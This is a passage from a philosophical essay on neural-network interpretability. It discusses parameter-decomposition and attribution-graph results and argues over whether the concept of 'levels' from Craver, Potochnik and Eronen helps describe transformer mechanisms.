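The 2025 method gives a clear answer on some small networks. One such network compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, using a separate column of the weight matrix for each input. Given 20 subcomponents, the method matched five to these columns and left the rest close to zero. The five matched the columns' directions almost perfectly and their lengths to within about 1%, whereas the earlier method's components were about 10% too short.

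The researchers then inserted a matrix that passes its two dimensions through unchanged. The method found two subcomponents for it, but the earlier method failed. A transcoder could imitate such a layer with ever more specialised features. Extra subcomponents don't help in this way, because they must still sum to the same weights.

Another network has 50 neurons and learns to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). The new method splits its input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function and each spread over many neurons. It splits the output weights into 50 subcomponents that all act together, which the researchers interpret as a single component. The earlier method had divided the output weights into about 100 components, which the researchers now attribute to a poor choice of how many components to allow. Their interpretation is plausible because the new decomposition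 follows the original computation more closely. But they were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the test did not check the method against a known mechanism. With a stronger penalty on importance, the new method also splits the output weights into roughly 100 subcomponents, but reconstruction is worse.

### Parts of a language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The attention subcomponents typically spanned several heads, so the method's divisions do not follow the model's architecture.

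The subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 2.71 originally and 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on. It rose to 2.84 with random masks, and to 2.94 with only the subcomponents that had some causal importance.

Adversarial masks were much more damaging. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and about 25 after 160, and the researchers accept that the decomposition is not robust to such a test. They argue that complete robustness is the wrong target. A network may fit many circuits into few neurons, and the inactive circuits then add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel. An unrestricted adversary could remove only the noise of one sign, so they require it to use the same masks on a whole batch of texts. This restriction is reasonable,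 but the number of optimisation steps is still a choice, and a subcomponent that seems unnecessary under a weak test may prove necessary under a stronger one.

The choice of test also changes the diagrams. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning the graph with adversarial masks left 158 subcomponents, while using the causal importances as masks left only 14. The smaller graph predicted the bracket but failed completely under adversarial masks. It still identified useful parts, since removing two of its subcomponents from the original model reduced the probability of ">" to 0.046 and shifted the model towards other closing brackets and delimiters.

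### Parts or a translation?

The network with 50 neurons contains examples of both parts and abstractions. Its 50 output subcomponents always act together, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they need not line up with any particular directions. We could replace them with another 50 that have the same sum. Individually, they only re-describe the matrix, as a translation would, so only the whole matrix is a plausible component. The 100 input subcomponents are better candidates for parts in Craver's sense. Each contributes to a different function, and an experimenter can remove it to see whether that function fails.

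Although the subcomponents' weights are summed, their effects do not simply add up, because the units apply their non-linear function afterwards. In the example network, removing either subcomponent changes the answer on (1,0,0,1), but removing both does not. The sum is therefore not an aggregate in Craver's sense, unlike the mass of a sand pile. The subcomponents also do not fit Craver's spatial idea of a part, since several can contribute to the same weight. But a mechanist who accepts R1 and R2 as components despite their shared units should accept the subcomponents too.

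Splitting the weights does not make the description more abstract, because the subcomponents and the remainder still add up to the original network. The split is not always a translation either, because a matrix can have more subcomponents than independent directions, and researchers can then set the subcomponents' activations to combinations that no input could produce. The language-model study cautions that calling the subcomponents a network's true mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy settings have true mechanisms.

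### The chain from network to diagram

A published supernode diagram is several steps away from the model it describes. The table uses figures from different experiments by Ameisen and colleagues.

| Step | Kind of step | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Swap MLP layers for transcoders | Substitution | Same next token on 50% of test prompts for the 18-layer model |
| Fix attention and normalisation, and add error terms | Substitution | None on the prompt; after a perturbation, changes one layer later have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
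| Write the run as nodes and linear edges | Re-description | None, because the sums are exact |
| Prune the graph | Selection | Completeness of 0.70 on the acronym prompt |
| Group features into supernodes | Merging | Not measured |
| Draw the most noteworthy supernodes | Selection | Not measured |

Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups are coherent. They choose not to score the final diagrams, which often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. We cannot add up the reported errors either, because they measure different things on different prompts. The Dallas experiments are valuable because they test the final diagram on the original model, although only for a few interventions.

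Parameter decomposition replaces the first substitution with a re-description. A graph of its subcomponents still involves selection, and the 158-node and 14-node graphs differ in this selection. Bushnaq and colleagues also provide a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely used it because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually. A cluster that keeps all its members is a larger candidate part, but if we replace its members with one strength and one label, it has to pass the same test as a supernode.

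## Would interpretability lose anything by giving up talk of levels?

Interpretability researchers could stop using the word "level" and lose very little if they said "size", "depth", "composition" or "abstraction" instead. Several philosophers of science have recommended a similar change for biology and neuroscience. They argue that nature does not come in layers, and that people who talk as if it did infer too much. Some of their arguments also apply to trained networks, but others fail because engineers designed the architecture and know exactly what it contains.

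### Layers and trees

The best-known layered picture of nature comes from Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, who in 1958 listed six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Things at each level consist of things from the level below. Eronen (2015) explains in *Levels of Organization* that Oppenheim and Putnam wanted an order in which to reduce the sciences to one another. It might be possible to reduce psychology to biology, biology to chemistry and chemistry to physics, even though nobody expects to reduce psychology directly to physics. The list has no obvious place for a glacier, a microchip or a neutron star.

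William Wimsatt drew levels as a branching tree instead of a stack, so that different things could have different series of parts. He also suggested that levels are sizes at which nature is especially regular and predictable. Single atoms would form one of the peaks on a graph of regularity against size. Wimsatt accepted that some systems, which he called "causal thickets", have no neat levels, but he still thought levels were an important feature of the natural world.

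### Nests instead of layers

Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, argued that levels mostly lack the broad implications philosophers and biologists expect of them. Potochnik extends the argument in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels* by separating six relations that people use to rank things: part and whole, mechanism and component, size, speed, realisation and abstraction. The rankings often disagree. In an old water pipe, for example, the metal of a single solder joint deforms very slowly, but once enough joints have deformed, the whole water system fails suddenly, so the larger process is the faster one.

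Potochnik then argues that none of the six provides levels by itself, because levels must at least let us compare things that are not parts of each other, and none of the six does. For example, the familiar series of organism, organs, tissues and cells does not fit the many multicellular organisms that have no organs. If all organisms are at one level and must consist of the same kinds of parts, the next level down has to be cells, and organs and tissues drop out. If each kind of organism has its own series instead, we cannot match the steps of one series to those of another. She concludes that composition gives us nests, in which wholes contain parts, rather than levels that extend from one whole to the next.

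A biologist can solve this problem by borrowing levels from a particular theory. For example, a ranking based on the major transitions in evolution puts bacteria at the same level as the organelles inside our cells. This ranking may help someone who studies the history of life, but it leaves out tissues and organs, which a developmental biologist needs. Herbert Simon, who made evolutionary levels famous in 1962, nevertheless counted tissues and organs among his levels. Potochnik complains that people who have justified levels for one purpose tend to use them for another.

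She also rejects the defence that levels are a useful rough guide even if nobody can define them precisely. Biologists use "gene" in several ways too, but she sees genes, unlike levels, as central to much of their work. Defenders say that levels help with tasks such as taking a system apart to see how the parts produce its behaviour. Potochnik replies that thinking about parts and wholes is enough. She worries that the habit of looking for levels hides other patterns, and suggests that scientists try thinking in terms of networks or of causes that act across many scales. In a talk, *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022), she considers dropping levels in all but the most specific and narrow uses.

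Describing a neural network as a network of connected parts, without levels, is accurate but doesn't explain much. The residual stream lets every attention head and MLP layer in a transformer affect almost everything that comes later, and a graph of these connections looks much the same before and after training. To find out what the trained model is doing, researchers have to group components or summarise them, so they still need composition and abstraction.

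Potochnik and McGill suggested a modest replacement for levels, "quasi-levels", which are ranges of size in which one kind of cause dominates. In their example, chance mostly determines how a species spreads over a few metres, competition and other interactions between species matter at about a kilometre, habitat at tens to hundreds of kilometres, and climate across a continent. In a language model, different kinds of head might similarly dominate at different distances along the text, since some heads copy from the previous token while induction heads can look much further back. But this would be a finding about distance, and the word "level" would add nothing to it. Another critic of traditional levels proposes ranking processes by speed, which has even less to offer here, because the layers compute in turn within a single run and the slow changes are the ones that training makes to the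 weights.

### The trouble with "same level"

Eronen criticizes levels of mechanism, which he regards as the best available account of levels. The main example in *No Levels, No Problems* (Eronen, 2013) is the retina, where rod and cone cells convert light into electrical signals. Both contain the same type of ion channel, which does the same job in each. But a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are components of different cells, so on Craver's account they are neither at the same level nor at different levels.

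Craver's condition for being at the same level leaves open what counts as a component, and Eronen argues that neither reading works. If components of components count, as the test of mutual manipulability implies, a cone is at the same level as a channel inside a rod, because neither is a component of the other. To avoid this, Eronen considers counting only components that are not part of any other component. This puts a cell's outer segment at the same level as a single photon that hits it, although they differ in size by a factor of at least ten million. It also means that some things that act on each other are not at the same level. Glutamate released by a rod binds to receptors on the next cell, but the glutamate and the receptors belong to different components, which conflicts with Craver and Bechtel's claim that causes act within a level.

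The same thing happens in the example network. Suppose we treat H1 and H2 as one component, which compares the first pair, and H3 and H4 as another, which compares the second.

- H1 and H3 are the same kind of unit, in the same layer, and do corresponding jobs, but they belong to different components. Like the channels in the rod and the cone, they have no level relative to each other.
- K1 is a direct component of answering the question, and H1 is only a component of a component. They are therefore not at the same level, although H1 feeds K1.
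- If we do not recognise the two groups as components, H1, H3 and K1 are all direct components and are all at the same level.

The network is the same in the first case and the last. Whether H1 and H3 are at the same level depends on whether we count the groups as components, and Craver's tests don't settle that. We can describe how H1 and H3 are related without mentioning levels, by saying that they have the same depth and size and do the same job for different pairs.

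Eronen therefore proposes to replace levels with composition and scale, where scale usually means size or speed. He accepts calling the direct components of a mechanism a "level" if this doesn't imply anything more about them, such as that they resemble each other or interact only among themselves. He also doubts that neuroscientists depend on the idea. The phrase "cellular level" appeared in fewer than 3.5% of the articles that *The Journal of Neuroscience* published over ten years. This is weak evidence, since an author can use the idea without the phrase by writing about cells and their parts. More usefully, Eronen notes that when neuroscientists do write about levels, they most often mean stages of processing, from the retina to the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers also use the word this way, and they need depth as a separate notion because neither size nor composition captures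 this meaning.

### How Craver defends levels

Craver has conceded part of this. Eronen reports that Craver no longer thinks his account needs a criterion for being at the same level, only one for being at different levels. Eronen doubts that it makes sense to speak of levels at all if nothing can be at the same one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "level", since both accept that mechanisms have components, that components have components, and that things in separate branches need not be comparable. Interpretability researchers can use the revised test for components without settling this disagreement, because none of the test's three experiments depends on whether two things are at the same level.

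Craver thinks "level" has several legitimate uses, and says that defending levels of mechanism as the only true one would be "as pointless as eliminativism", the view that we should abandon levels altogether. In a 2022 talk, *Defending Levels*, he calls eliminativism an over-reaction to a real problem, that people assume one kind of level implies another. He distinguishes levels that help to explain natural phenomena, levels that describe one system from different vantage points, such as Marr's, and clusters of research on things of similar size. He thinks the first two kinds are useful and is less sure about the third. The title of his 2025 article in *Synthese*, *Defending Levels by Trading Waves for Trees*, seems to refer to Wimsatt's two pictures, the peaks of regularity and the branching tree. The tree also suits networks better, because they certainly have parts within parts, whether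 or not they are more predictable at some sizes than at others.

Potochnik agrees that the uses of "level" differ and that people should at least keep track of them. Her objection to Craver is practical, since people have kept confusing the uses despite such warnings. Two examples from interpretability give her some support. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and Vilas and colleagues, were careful enough to add footnotes saying which levels they meant, but their main texts still made it easy to confuse size or composition with abstraction.

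Some neuroscientists and philosophers want to do without levels in experiments as well. *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism* argues that philosophers have assumed levels in their debates over reduction, and that new tools suggest we can drop the assumption. Interpretability researchers can already skip the intermediate steps by changing one unit and reading off the final answer. For example, if we hold H4 at 0 on the input (1,0,0,1), the answer switches to "no". The experiment shows that H4 matters but not why. To explain the result, we have to add that H3 and H4 together record whether the second pair differs. That explanation doesn't need the word "level", but it does need a variable between the unit and the answer.

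### Heads, layers and the designer's parts list

Comparing an attention head with an MLP layer is a good way to test whether "same level" means anything in a transformer. GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with twelve heads and an MLP layer.

| Way of ranking | Are a head and the MLP layer of its block equal? |
|---|---|
| Size | No. A head has about 197,000 weights and the MLP layer about 4.7 million, 24 times as many |
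| Depth | No in GPT-2, where the heads run first. Yes in Pythia models, where both read the same residual stream and run side by side |
| Steps down from the block | No. The MLP layer is one step down, and a head is two, because the twelve heads form an attention layer |
| Craver's negative condition | Neither is a component of the other, so nothing puts them at different levels |
| Nodes in a circuit graph | Often yes, because many researchers use heads and whole MLP layers as nodes |

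The five rankings give conflicting answers, but this is harmless because nobody needs a single answer. A researcher who ablates the head and then the MLP layer will want to know their sizes, since removing the MLP layer's 4.7 million weights is a more drastic change than removing the head. A researcher tracing a signal will want to know which runs first. Neither would learn more by deciding which ranking gives the true levels.

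We can also use the designers' parts list to answer some of the sceptics' arguments. Potochnik's main requirement was that parts of different wholes be comparable, and in a transformer they are. All 144 heads in GPT-2 small have the same size and design, every MLP layer contains the same number of neurons, and the code specifies where one head ends and the next begins. So there is no problem like that of the organisms without organs, at least until we compare a transformer with some other kind of network. Potochnik allows that a few narrow domains may have workable levels, citing Alan Love's example of the four levels of protein structure. The parts of a transformer look like another such domain. The network really has these divisions, even though engineers imposed them.

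Potochnik's warning about stretching levels beyond their purpose still applies. The parts list describes how engineers built the network, but an interpreter wants to know how the trained network uses those parts. What the network learns may not follow the boundaries between them. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a small language model, the attention subcomponents typically spanned several heads. Assuming that each head does one job because it is one item on the list resembles the mistake Potochnik finds in Simon, who carried levels over from evolution to development.

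### Features spread over several layers

Features that occupy more than one layer are the hardest to assign to a level. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder, for example, can write to many layers, so it has a range of depths. This is awkward only if every feature must have a level. Researchers can instead report where the feature reads and writes.

The case is harder when two descriptions disagree about how many features there are. On Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder replaced a path of seven successive features with features in the first layer. Calling the seven features low-level and the single one high-level would mean, in terms of composition, that the seven are working parts of a larger thing that keeps the signal going. In terms of abstraction, it would mean that one variable can stand for all seven.

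The two claims need different evidence. For the first, researchers would have to show that each of the seven features contributes to keeping the signal going, for example by suppressing the fourth and checking whether the signal weakens. The second requires a single value to predict the effects of the permitted interventions, whether or not each feature contributes. If researchers suppress only the fourth feature, the single variable has no matching value, since the first three are still on. The shorter description is then correct for changes to the signal as a whole but does not cover changes to one layer. A reader cannot tell from the phrase "a higher-level feature" which claim the researchers have tested.

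### Units that serve many circuits

The units, heads and layers that designers specify nest perfectly, with each weight in one matrix and each neuron in one layer. The parts that do particular jobs overlap. In Bushnaq and colleagues' network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, one neuron helps to compute many functions. In a diagram of functions and their components, most neurons would belong to several overlapping groups.

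Potochnik makes the same point about a sodium ion, which may be part of an elephant or of a salt solution and has no level of its own. The problem is greater in networks because a neuron can belong to many circuits at once, whereas an ion is usually in one place at a time. This means that no single "level of neurons" or "level of circuits" can be defined by function across a whole model. The problem is much less serious for Craver's account, which gives each activity its own hierarchy, so a neuron can be below function 1 in one hierarchy and below function 2 in another without contradiction.

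Craver makes each hierarchy of levels depend on the choice of an activity, and some philosophers argue that he therefore can't treat the hierarchies as a real feature of the world. He holds that a mechanism's functions depend partly on the investigator's interests. If so, which parts count as components also depends partly on those interests, and so does the hierarchy.

The first step of this argument is right, since whether H4 counts as a component in the example network depends on the activity we choose. But once we have chosen an activity, such as comparing the first pair, our interests don't affect whether H4 contributes to it. The hierarchy is therefore relative to a question, but the answer is a fact about the network.

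Hierarchies of mechanisms in artificial networks depend partly on what a researcher chooses to explain, even though these networks, unlike brains, have an explicit goal set by their designers. A language model is trained to predict the next token. This goal does not depend on what an interpreter finds interesting, but it fixes only the activity at the top. In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers make the right name less likely, so they seem to work against the function that the researchers picked out. They may help with prediction in general, perhaps by keeping the model from being too confident. The researcher still has to choose whether to explain the task or prediction in general, and the two choices give different hierarchies.

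### What the arguments leave alone

Most of these arguments do not apply to abstraction. Eronen restricts his case to levels of organisation, in which wholes are above their parts, and the channels in rods and cones are a problem only for an account of parts. Potochnik does discuss abstraction, but she treats it as a relation between representations, and her main complaint is that it is very different from what people have meant by levels in nature. One can agree with her and still say that the three-gate algorithm is a more abstract description of the example network.

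The algorithm is a higher-level description than the network because it leaves out detail and still predicts the effects of the interventions it covers. Scale and composition also cannot replace abstraction, since the algorithm is neither bigger than the network nor a whole that contains it. If interpretability researchers followed Eronen's advice strictly and kept only scale and composition, they could not explain what makes the algorithm the higher-level description.

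One of Potochnik's arguments does apply to abstraction. We can make any description more specific in different ways, so abstraction produces branches, as it does with the B1 and B2 models. She adds that Marr's levels are only as useful as the theory behind them, and would lose their importance if computational models of the mind turned out to have limited value. This is less of a concern for neural networks than for brains, because a network is a computation. But it is still an open question for each trained network whether it also runs some shorter algorithm that a person could write down.

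### Rewording the multilevel programmes

Several proposals for interpretability recommend studying networks at many levels. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He and colleagues (2024) sort methods for analysing brains and networks by Marr's three levels. Vilas and colleagues also want explanations that use several levels. If the sceptics are right, we should be able to state what these proposals claim without using the word "level".

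| Claim | The same claim without "level" | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can explain a network at the level of neurons, circuits or modules (Vilas and colleagues) | They can choose small parts, groups of connected parts or large parts as the variables of an explanation | Yes, as a claim about size |
| Going from neurons to directions changes the level of abstraction (Vilas and colleagues) | It changes the variables, and the result is more abstract only if it leaves information out | Only in some cases |
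| Each of Marr's levels needs its own methods (He and colleagues) | Questions about the task, the algorithm and the weights need different methods | Partly |
| Low-level explanations may be hard to turn into higher-level ones (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | A full list of features and connections may not reveal a smaller causal model that predicts the effects of interventions | Yes, and it is easier to test |

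The second claim changes most, because a rotation alone discards no information. Information is lost when researchers keep only two of the sixteen directions for each variable, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did in one of their tests. With the word "level", a single sentence could cover both cases, but it is true only of the second.

The third claim holds only in part, because a single experiment can provide evidence about more than one of Marr's levels. When we replace the values of H3 and H4 with those from another input, the result is evidence that these units are components involved in the task, which is a conclusion about the hardware. It is also evidence that they carry the variable B2, which is a conclusion about the algorithm. Classifying the method under only one level would leave out one of these uses.

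Advocates of multilevel analysis also hope to connect a network's structure with its behaviour, so that discoveries about one limit the possible accounts of the other. This hope doesn't depend on the word "level" either. The first hidden layer of the example network does not preserve the first symbol, so an algorithm that stores this symbol there can't be right, however well it predicts the answers. In the other direction, the three-gate algorithm suggests looking for a group of units that responds only to whether the second pair matches, and H3 and H4 form such a group. Both inferences rely on a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, which a researcher has to supply whether or not the two descriptions are called "levels".
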